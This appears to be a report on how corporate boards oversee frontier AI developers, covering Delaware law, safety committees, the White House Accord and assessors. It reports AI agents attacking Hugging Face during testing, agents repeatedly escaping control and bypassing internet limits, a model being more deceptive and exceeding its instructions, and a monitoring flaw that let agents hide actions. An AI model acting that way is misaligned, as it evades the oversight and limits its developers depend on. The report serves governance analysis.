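Delaware law doesn't require directors to have expertise in any subject. Its judges have paid more attention to whether a board has a regular way to learn about the danger that could destroy the company.

The Blue Bell case, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, is the leading example. Listeria in the company's ice cream killed three people in 2015. According to the stockholder's complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received alarming reports about the company's factories, but the board's minutes contained no sign that the directors had heard about them. The directors replied that Blue Bell had to follow food safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed them on operations.

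In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court held that Blue Bell's directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor food safety themselves, because the company made only ice cream and food safety was "mission critical". The court assumed the complaint was accurate and decided only that the lawsuit could proceed. But oversight claims against directors had nearly always failed at that stage, so boards paid attention to the ruling.

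The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft, in October 2018 and March 2019, had killed 346 people. The judge found that the complaint supported a strong case because no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety, the directors hadn't discussed it regularly, and employees' safety complaints had no reliable route to the board. The complaint alleged that the directors had treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem.

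Boeing's directors knew a lot about aviation. One had run Continental Airlines and another had run General Electric's aircraft engine business. But they allegedly never built a system for finding out whether the planes were safe.

The lawsuit was settled, with insurers paying Boeing $237.5 million. Boeing agreed to appoint, within a year, another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to have at least three directors with such experience. It also agreed to create an ombudsperson role to handle employees' safety concerns. The two sides negotiated these terms, so they reflect what stockholders' lawyers thought worth asking for rather than legal requirements.

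In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place. A month later, experts reviewing Boeing for the aviation regulator reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over the company's safety culture. The new directors may have prevented worse accidents, and a board can't inspect aircraft itself. But even well-qualified directors depended on people lower in the company to tell them the truth.

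OpenAI and Anthropic both have board committees for safety, so they are in a better position than Blue Bell or Boeing was. After a disaster, a stockholder would be more likely to argue that the directors had a warning and ignored it. Christiano, a member of OpenAI's safety committee, has written that OpenAI is not on track to reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level. His statement would help the stockholder's case, because his colleagues can hardly claim that they never heard it. An expert on a board can therefore make it harder for the other directors to claim ignorance.

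The oversight duty is mostly about legal compliance, so it covers less at AI developers than at Blue Bell or Boeing, which worked under detailed safety rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, narrows this gap by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A board that ignored whether staff followed the framework would be taking a legal risk as well as a moral one.

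### Does one expert let the other directors stop thinking?

Some people who accept all this still oppose appointing a designated expert. They think the other directors would stop reading the safety reports and do whatever the expert recommends. Decisions on the most important subject would then reflect one person's judgement, even though the whole board had approved them.

Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on a committee they don't belong to, or on a competent expert whom the company chose with reasonable care. When the SEC wrote its financial expert rule, it stated that being named the financial expert doesn't add to a director's legal duties or reduce anyone else's.

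Expertise can increase a director's risk of liability in Delaware. In *Emerging Communications* (2004), a controlling stockholder had bought out the other stockholders at $10.25 a share, but the court found that the fair value was $38.05. It held one outside director personally liable, partly because he was a professional investor in the industry and must have known that the price was too low. It did not hold less knowledgeable directors liable. The ruling gives expert directors a good reason to speak up, but it may also discourage cautious experts from joining a board.

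Too many experts can also harm a board. In *When Experts Become Liabilities* (2016), Juan Almandoz and András Tilcsik followed more than a thousand small American banks. Among banks facing high uncertainty, those with a larger share of bankers on their boards were more likely to fail. The researchers attributed this to overconfidence, rigid thinking and too little open disagreement. Directors from other fields seem to have been more willing to ask basic questions. Frontier AI is also highly uncertain, so a board made up entirely of AI researchers would be a bad idea even if enough of them were available.

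Two experts are probably better than one if they don't think alike. Suppose each expert misses a serious flaw in a safety test 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 9% of the time. If they learned from the same people and share the same blind spots, the figure could be close to 30%. Kolter is best known for research on how attackers can fool AI systems, while Christiano has concentrated on systems that might turn against their developers, so they should catch some different mistakes.

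Boards can also make it harder for non-experts to simply defer to an expert director. The chair could ask for the non-experts' questions before the expert gives an opinion, or have a second expert argue against the first. Directors who can't design a safety test can still learn enough in a few days to notice when an answer doesn't address the question.

Even without an expert colleague, directors who don't understand a safety report usually still defer to someone. They rely on the managers who wrote it, who know a great deal but usually want to release the model. It's better for them to defer to an expert who doesn't report to the chief executive. Directors of the OpenAI Foundation now have such a colleague, but when the boards of OpenAI Group and Anthropic vote on how much to spend on safety or how fast to build the next model, no voting director fits that description.

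## Can a board committee stop a dangerous model?

Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano can help halt a release as members of the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), though they have no vote on the board of OpenAI's operating company. Outsiders don't know whether the committee has ever halted a release. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 if it had halted or changed any, he declined to say because its proceedings are confidential.

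### From advisory group to veto

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, shortly after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's research on controlling highly capable AI, had left. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. According to Webtekno's Turkish report *OpenAI Yeni Güvenlik Takımını Duyurdu*, the chief scientist and the heads of the safety and security teams also took part. These employees knew the most about OpenAI's safeguards, but they were reviewing their own work alongside Altman, their boss. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, which would decide what to do about them.

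That September OpenAI turned it into an independent board committee that could delay a release until the company had met safety criteria, Tweakers reported in *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Altman left the committee, Kolter became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone. This was a big improvement, although OpenAI had granted the power voluntarily and could have withdrawn it.

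OpenAI's agreements with Delaware and California in October 2025 made the committee's power to stop a release much harder to withdraw. The committee now belongs to the Foundation, and its chair can't be a director of the company. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Without that provision, managers could have set lenient thresholds and then told the committee that the model had passed.

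### What the committee can halt and what it hears

The committee's clearest power is a veto over releases, which comes late in a model's development. Staff may train, test and use a model inside the company for months before any customer does. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident, which arose much earlier. The argument supports the kind of access that Apollo, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, was asking for. But it is right about this incident, and a veto over releases would not have stopped the attack either.

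The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models and can require safety measures during development. So it could probably order staff to stop a dangerous test if it knew about the test.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, a group of staff reviews the evidence about a model and advises senior managers, who decide whether to release it. The committee can examine the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI therefore releases a model that managers have approved unless directors intervene. If a committee of four split evenly, the release would go ahead, whereas a rule requiring the committee's approval would stop it.

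OpenAI said in 2024 that its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. It also promised regular reports on the testing of current and future models and on the results of monitoring after release. Kolter now also receives the information that the company's directors regularly receive. Nearly all of this comes from management, and the timing matters as much as the content. A briefing a month before a launch leaves time for another test, but a committee briefed the day before would have to choose between trusting the staff and disrupting the launch.

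The committee could be powerful even if it has never halted a model. Managers who expect a veto may delay a model themselves, and directors take much less risk by quietly asking for two more weeks of testing than by dismissing a chief executive. But a committee that never hears about serious problems wouldn't halt anything either, so outsiders can't tell whether a committee is powerful from the fact that it has never halted a model.

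### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's committee consists of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. They are full directors of the company that builds the models, so they also vote on its budget and on who runs it, which Kolter and Christiano can't do at OpenAI.

The committee has only two members, and under Delaware's default rules both must attend and agree for it to act. A no vote from either man would therefore prevent a halt if the committee has the power to halt releases, but would prevent a release if Anthropic needs the committee's approval.

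Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy left the decision to management. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" judged whether a model's safeguards were good enough, then had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. This gave directors useful advance notice, but the policy didn't require their consent. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and set up the committee.

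A board can normally change its committee's powers by resolution. OpenAI has less freedom to do this because it would need California's consent to change its agreement. But at Anthropic, directors elected by the trust could object to a change, while at OpenAI most of the directors who oversee the committee also sit on the company's board.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary promises. The table lists the accord's four layers, as described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and the most important open question about each.

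| Layer | What the company promises | Open question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company controls | To monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and to stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access | How much of a model's activity must the monitoring cover? |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and fix any problems | Does the team answer to management? |
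| External auditor | To have an independent outsider assess the controls | Who picks the auditor and decides what they may see? |
| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor | Can the committee stop anything? |

The fourth layer is the most useful for boards, because it would give directors information that doesn't come only from the chief executive. But a duty to oversee and receive reports is much weaker than a veto, since a company could keep this promise with a committee that read every report but had no power to delay a launch.

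"Independent" could also mean very different things, because stock exchanges test for it differently from courts and charity regulators. Applying the term to auditors raises further questions, such as whether a firm is independent if a developer provides most of its income. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, which might settle some of these questions, but Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings could create antitrust problems.

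IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has said the outside assessments it began in November support its commitments under the Accord. Anthropic had already promised to bring in outside evaluators when it signed, so if it keeps that promise, the Accord won't deserve much of the credit. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two outside directors and seems to fit the fourth layer. Signing the Accord isn't evidence that Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI has such a committee. The best evidence would be a list of the committee's members and a document setting out its powers.

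### The case for internal audit

An internal audit team checks whether a company's risk controls work and reports to the board instead of senior management. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that AI developers should copy this practice from other industries before they invent anything new.

His argument uses the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. At an AI developer, the first line would be the researchers and engineers who build and run the models. They are responsible for the risks they create. The second would be the safety and security specialists who help them and challenge their decisions. The third is internal audit, which has no part in building models or setting the rules, so it can tell the board whether the other two lines are doing what they claim.

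Schuett thinks developers need an internal audit team because dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably, even the best methods for assessing them are weak, and developers don't seem to follow good practice in managing risk. The team could find safeguards that exist only on paper, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and act as a contact for whistleblowers.

The team in the Accord's second layer would do a different job, closer to that of the second line. It is supposed to check the controls and fix any problems, so it would soon be checking its own repairs. A company could keep this team for repairs and add a separate audit team, but the Accord doesn't clearly require that.

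Schuett cites some encouraging studies that associate internal audit with stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. These are mostly correlations, and well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. None of the studies concerned frontier AI developers, and it's much easier to check whether somebody approved an invoice than whether a monitor would catch a deceptive model.

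He also lists three drawbacks: internal audit slows work down, senior managers can capture it, and its value depends on how well the auditors spot bad practices. Capture seems the most serious. If the chief executive sets the head auditor's pay, the auditor will have little independence, even if the organisation chart shows a reporting line to the board. The obvious remedy is for a committee of outside directors to hire, pay and dismiss the head auditor.

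The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, while Nasdaq, which Anthropic chose, does not. Even an NYSE-listed company could meet this requirement with a team of accountants who never review safety tests.

### Getting past management

A board hears about a problem only if somebody tells it. Suppose researchers' warnings have to go through a team leader, a head of department and the chief executive, and each passes on 80% of the warnings they receive. About half would reach the board. This can happen without any dishonesty if each person occasionally decides that a problem is too small to mention or already under control.

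OpenAI staff noticed suspicious activity two weeks before the Hugging Face attack but saw no need to stop the test. If staff alone decided whether to tell the committee about the activity, its legal powers were useless during those two weeks. A rule could remove that discretion by requiring staff to report certain events to the committee within a day, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission. The rule would also produce false alarms, but directors can tolerate a few.

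Whistleblowers can also inform the board without going through management. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give employees who work on the most serious risks an anonymous reporting channel, and to share the reports with directors at least every quarter. This gives the board information that the chief executive can't quietly remove. But a quarterly report in early June would have included nothing that led up to the attack.

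People will also use these channels only if they think it is safe. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI apparently said they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders. The dismissals may have been justified, since a company has to protect its secrets, but he thinks they could discourage others from speaking to outside assessors. Employees who aren't sure what they may say will probably say less. OpenAI could reduce the damage by stating explicitly that staff can tell the SSC anything.

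The committee would also need staff to read what it received. Kolter is a professor and Christiano has a government job, and neither can spend every day studying logs. Ten full-time staff at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, which an owner with more than $100 billion in shares can easily afford. The staff could follow models through training, talk to researchers and tell the committee which reports deserved its attention. They would have to work for the committee, because staff on loan from the company would go back to the managers they had been checking.

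### Outside assessors

Altman promised on 12 September 2026 that outside evaluators would have access to OpenAI's systems similar to an employee's. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle was that a company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could use, but it doesn't require the board to wait. Ideally, a board committee should see the findings as soon as management does.

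OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, each put one researcher inside the company to examine how it monitored its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* says they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, a period that includes the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact.

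The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can find things a developer has missed. A board committee needs this kind of report in full, since the company's directors would keep any necessary secrets confidential.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a larger programme with four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.
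- METR is looking for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce is checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

These projects are useful, but assessors get much less access than employees do. They can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with staff who aren't on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards exist yet for this work. An internal audit team would normally start by checking whether the company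 follows its own safety rules. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four is checking this at OpenAI, though it is what he cares about most.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses whom they may meet. The objection is fair, though some vetting is unavoidable when outsiders could take secrets to a rival. More access wouldn't solve everything, either. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material and so few days that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one investigator described the agents' work as often wrong or overconfident.

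The assessors have some protection against being used for publicity. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo can't publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

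OpenAI's protocols also cover oversight and dispute resolution. The most important feature of any such procedure is who makes the final decision. If a manager decides, an assessor who wants more access has to persuade the people whose work is under review. It would be better for the SSC to decide, because its members can consider only the mission when they deal with safety, and because they would then learn about the disagreement.

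The first serious dispute became public within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had reduced the scope of the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. He added that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during their talks. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither man publicly named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so it's hard to tell who is right. Nightingale, a safety nonprofit, expects Apollo to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. The procedure is unclear, but it hadn't satisfied Apollo by early December.

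### How oversight worked in 2026

The Hugging Face attack is the clearest case of a board committee having power without information. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the attack in November, notes OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. If so, OpenAI's managers could not have warned the committee during the attack. But they could have told the committee about the earlier warning signs, which the complaint accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing.

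The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If the allegation is true, a board committee that heard about each incident soon after it happened would have had many chances to demand better controls, while one that heard about only the worst few might reasonably have thought that they were unrelated accidents.

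OpenAI then paused some of its work twice. In August, according to Axios, it stopped one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In late September, the Press Trust of India reported, it paused training and other work with its most capable models after an agent in a training run bypassed limits on its internet access. Both pauses were costly, and OpenAI deserves some credit for them. They affected training and internal use, which a veto over releases doesn't cover.

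Management announced the pauses. The committee could have required them as safety measures, but the announcements don't show whether it did. Knowing who decided when work could restart would be just as useful, since by then managers have a reason to resume: customers are waiting and expensive computers are idle.

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model had done badly on alignment tests. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says it was more deceptive than earlier models and more inclined to exceed its instructions. CBS News quoted the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

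This decision is the best evidence so far that safety tests can stop a commercially important release at OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence about the board committee. Jackson describes the decision as apparently unilateral, meaning that no government forced OpenAI to make it. Managers may have acted alone, consulted the committee or expected it to refuse. Jackson argues that a private company shouldn't be making such a decision. A strong board committee would only partly address his objection, because its members would still belong to the organisation that built the model.

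OpenAI also didn't say whether it would keep testing the model internally, according to Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. After July, that question matters as much as the release, because a model that tends to exceed its instructions could do a lot of damage even if it is never released.

### Following GPT-6 Astra through the layers

GPT-6 Astra is the more revealing case because OpenAI did release it. The Accord didn't exist yet, but its four layers are a convenient way to follow the decision.

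In August, OpenAI's own staff thought Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed this after more tests. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had put at this level, and the company said it needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI began rolling it out to selected organisations on 3 September.

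In the April 2025 framework, the second layer is the staff group that reviews the evidence and advises management. The group is a useful check, but its members work for the managers they advise, so it isn't internal audit in Schuett's sense.

The third layer was weak, at least with respect to embedded assessors. METR and Redwood had finished their pilot on 11 August, but they had examined the monitoring system, not whether Astra was fit to release. The four larger assessments started more than ten weeks after the rollout began.

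The committee had the power to stop the release. Because the rollout went ahead, it either chose not to use that power or had lifted any earlier objection. The two days between the announcement and the rollout don't show how long the committee had to decide, because OpenAI could have briefed it weeks earlier. Christiano had no vote on the release because he didn't join until 9 September.

The public record ends there because the committee deliberates in private. Outsiders would need its papers to learn which tests it saw, whether it asked for changes and whether anyone disagreed. California's lawsuit might eventually produce some of those papers. The state is suing both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, and it alleges that OpenAI answered earlier subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

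## How do boards compare at developers controlled by a founder or a parent company?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release over the chief executive's objections, and he can't replace its members on his own. A committee at Meta or SpaceX could try to do the same, but each company's founder runs it and has the votes to replace most or all of the board. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose two founders together hold about half the votes.

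The table draws on Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) and SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its June 2026 stock market listing. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so its board now oversees xAI's models.

| | Meta | Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | SpaceX (xAI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent directors, by the company's own count | 11 of 12 | 7 of 10 | No majority required |
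| Who has the votes | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, about half | Elon Musk, a majority |
| Committee closest to AI risk | Audit and privacy | Risk and compliance | Audit is the only one that must be fully independent |
| Independent directors' most relevant expertise | Software and technology investing | Computer science, and AI for designing proteins | Investing and corporate deals |

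### Meta

Meta is a controlled company, so Nasdaq does not require it to have a majority of independent directors. Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* do require one, and the company counts every director except Zuckerberg as independent.

Some of Meta's directors have substantial ties to the company or to its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. Hock Tan, a director until May 2026, runs the chip company Broadcom, which received about $2.3 billion from Meta in 2025. That was roughly 3.6% of Broadcom's revenue of about $64 billion that financial year. Tan could count as independent because Meta is listed on Nasdaq, which sets the limit for such payments at 5%, rather than on the New York Stock Exchange, which sets it at 2%.

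Peggy Alford chairs the Meta board committee that evaluates executives' performance, sets their pay and recommends new directors. From 2017 to 2019 she was chief financial officer of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation that Zuckerberg and his wife founded. Under the stock exchange's rules, that job doesn't automatically bar her from counting as independent, because it was at a different organisation and ended too long ago. When Meta's board explained why it considered Alford independent, it discussed the advertising that her current employer, eBay, buys from Meta, but not her job at the Initiative.

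Meta's audit and privacy committee oversees "product compliance", which includes generative AI along with cybersecurity and young users' wellbeing. A product can comply with every law and still be dangerous, so this duty doesn't clearly cover the risks of a frontier model. Meta also has a risk and strategy committee, but most of its listed duties concern strategy and growth. Its members are two technology investors, an energy investor and the head of the Ultimate Fighting Championship. None of Meta's independent directors made a career in AI research.

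### Alphabet

Alphabet's board has much more scientific knowledge. Its chair, John Hennessy, is a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the field's highest honour. Another director, Frances Arnold, won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and uses AI to design enzymes. Neither has specialised in AI safety, but both should be able to tell whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

They don't sit on the committees that oversee most of Alphabet's risks. In October 2025 the board created a Risk and Compliance Committee to oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, and appointed the three members of the audit committee to it. One of them, Robin Washington, also chairs the committee on executive pay and is president and chief operating and financial officer of the software company Salesforce. The new committee met once in 2025.

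Alphabet's description of the committee's duties doesn't mention AI, but the committee could treat a dangerous model as an operational risk. The full board is responsible for AI's strategic, execution and human rights risks. Because these responsibilities overlap, both groups might examine the problem, or each might expect the other to do it.

### SpaceX

SpaceX has used more of the freedom that controlled companies get. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control* (2026) reported that the company told investors it would need neither a majority of independent directors nor independent committees for pay and nominations. Musk's Class B shares alone elect a majority of the board. Fortune (2026) adds that he can be removed as chief executive, chairman or director only by a vote of those shares, so his removal would require his own votes.

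Some of SpaceX's independent directors have ties that matter for xAI. Donald Harrison, a director since 2015, is a senior executive at Google, one of xAI's main rivals. These roles conflicted much less when SpaceX mostly built rockets. Roelof Botha, an investor at Sequoia Capital, joined the board and its audit committee days after the listing. He was PayPal's chief financial officer more than two decades ago when Musk was its chief executive, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia’s Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026).

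Antonio Gracias, a director who isn't listed as independent, has a more direct interest in xAI's growth. He runs the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. Business Reporter says the prospectus disclosed AI infrastructure leases worth about $20.2 billion between Valor and xAI's subsidiaries, guaranteed by SpaceX or its affiliates. Slower development at xAI could hurt Valor, though the leases might require xAI to pay regardless.

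### Why the founder's votes matter more than the count

At an ordinary company, independent directors who disagree with the chief executive can appeal to the other shareholders. That wouldn't help at Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls a majority of the shareholder votes. The board could legally dismiss him, but he could then elect new directors who would reinstate him.

John Elkann's re-election to Meta's board in May 2026 shows how much Zuckerberg's votes count. Elkann received 82.7% of the vote, but the governance blog corpgov calculated in *Meta AGM Results* that he had only 44.6% without Zuckerberg's votes. Most other shareholders' votes went against him, perhaps partly because he had attended only about 70% of meetings the year before.

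Independent directors are still useful at a company controlled by its founder, because they can review deals between the founder and the company, and a group of them could resign publicly if the founder ignored a serious danger. But they can't make the founder delay a model if the founder is willing to lose them.

### How shareholders voted on AI oversight

Shareholders can propose changes, but at Meta these fail if Zuckerberg opposes them. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a proposal posted by an investor network, says he has more than 61% of the votes but 14% of the economic interest. Not every shareholder votes, so his share of the votes cast is larger. Based on the attendance figures Meta (2026) filed after its shareholder meeting, he had about 66% of the votes represented there.

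| Meta proposal, May 2026 | Support | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| End unequal voting rights | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish results by class of share | 20.1% | 64.7% |

Corpgov's percentages imply that the proposal on AI data use received about 505 million votes in favour and 4.45 billion against. Zuckerberg cast about 3.42 billion of the votes against. The calculation assumes that he voted all his shares with the board, which is very likely, but nobody outside Meta can confirm it until the company publishes results by share class.

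Both AI proposals would have lost even without his votes. Outside shareholders strongly wanted equal voting rights but were much less interested in new reports about AI. Neither AI proposal would have given directors more power over frontier models, so these votes are weak evidence of how a proposal for a proper safety committee would do.

SHARE (2026), a Canadian shareholder organisation, urged investors to support Proposal 12 at Alphabet's June 2026 meeting. Under the proposal, the board would write oversight of AI into the audit committee's charter. The board replied that it already oversaw AI as a whole, that its committees covered the related risks, and that its "unparalleled technical and scientific depth" made such a mandate unnecessary.

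The directors have that depth, but they didn't put Hennessy or Arnold on either risk committee. A written duty would also make it harder for the committee to neglect AI. Alphabet (2024) said that regular reports from its then Audit and Compliance Committee helped keep the board deeply involved in AI. The proposal would have made part of that practice mandatory.

Proposal 12 had very little chance of passing without the founders' support. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Page and Brin own most of the Class B shares. If they cast half of all votes and opposed a proposal, 15% support overall would mean that about 30% of the other votes were in favor.

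### Can a founder protect a company from its investors?

Meta's board defends unequal voting by saying that it lets directors and managers focus on the long term. This is a serious argument for anyone worried about AI risk, because Zuckerberg could delay a profitable model for a year and keep his job. At a company without a controlling shareholder, investors might respond to such a delay by selling their shares or electing new directors who would appoint a less cautious chief executive.

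Founders with this kind of control sometimes ignore investors for years. Reality Labs, Meta's virtual reality and wearables division, accounted for 18% of the company's $117.7 billion in costs in 2025, or about $21 billion. Many investors have complained about the division's losses, but Zuckerberg has kept funding it. This shows that he can be patient despite investor pressure, though in this case he was building a product he wanted rather than holding one back.

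Evidence from share prices suggests the benefits of founder control may fade. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that, at listing, investors tended to value companies with unequal voting rights more highly than similar companies, but the advantage disappeared within about six to nine years. A founder's vision may be worth most while the company is young. The study measured value to shareholders, so it can't show whether founders protect the public.

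The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents large American investors, objects most to extra voting rights with no end date. CII (2026) complained that extra votes at SpaceX would last until their owner transferred the shares. A cautious founder can be a better safeguard than a board that wants quick profits, but nobody can overrule a founder with voting control who changes their mind or turns out to be wrong.

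### DeepMind and xAI lost their protections

Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board to review its technology. In *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), the Wall Street Journal's Parmy Olson reported that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would give them some independence from Google. One idea was a nonprofit-style structure, because they thought a single corporation shouldn't control very powerful AI.

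Google ended the talks in 2021. Its commercial objection was reasonable, since it was paying for DeepMind's research and would have given up control of it. Olson reported that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work instead. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, which made a separation even less likely.

DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before they sold the company. Afterwards they could threaten to leave, but Google owned the shares and paid for the computers. OpenAI's nonprofit started from a stronger position because it already controlled the business when investors asked for changes, and because two attorneys general could go to court to protect its mission.

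xAI had a public mission in its legal form and gave it up. Musk founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had ended that status by May 2024, within months of Musk suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. The change may have had little practical effect, since the status constrains directors so little. But it shows that a legal mission gives weak protection if the founder can remove it and no outsider has to agree.

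### Hong Kong's rules

The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Hong Kong's listing rules require at least three independent directors, who must make up at least a third of the board. That is less than the majority American exchanges usually require, but Hong Kong doesn't exempt companies that have a controlling shareholder.

Hong Kong also limits a founder's influence over the choice of independent directors. If a company has shares with extra votes, as MiniMax does, each share gets only one vote when shareholders elect or remove an independent director. Under that rule, Zuckerberg would have had about 342 million votes on Elkann's re-election instead of 3.42 billion. Elkann would still have won, but with about 55% of the vote, so a little more opposition from outside shareholders could have removed him.

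By 2031, Hong Kong companies will also have to stop counting directors as independent after nine years on the board. By that standard, only three of Alphabet's ten directors, just short of a third, would be independent today. Hennessy has been a director since 2004, and the venture capitalists John Doerr and Ram Shriram since the 1990s. Long service can make directors harder to fool, but it also gives them more time to befriend the people they oversee.

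Hong Kong requires at least one independent director to have accounting or financial expertise but does not require any to have expertise in AI. Zhipu and MiniMax had promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, but neither had done so when researchers compared the industry's frameworks.

### What the safety frameworks promise

That comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 developers on 65 criteria. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% on one it covers moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% on one where it meets the highest standard. Firm promises score better than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria and two others reviewed the results.

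The two criteria on board-level oversight are whether a board committee oversees risk and whether a body outside the board provides additional oversight. The last column combines these with the other governance criteria, including audit, decision-making and whether staff can safely report problems.

| Developer | Board risk committee | Additional oversight body | Risk governance overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
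| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 0% | 25% |
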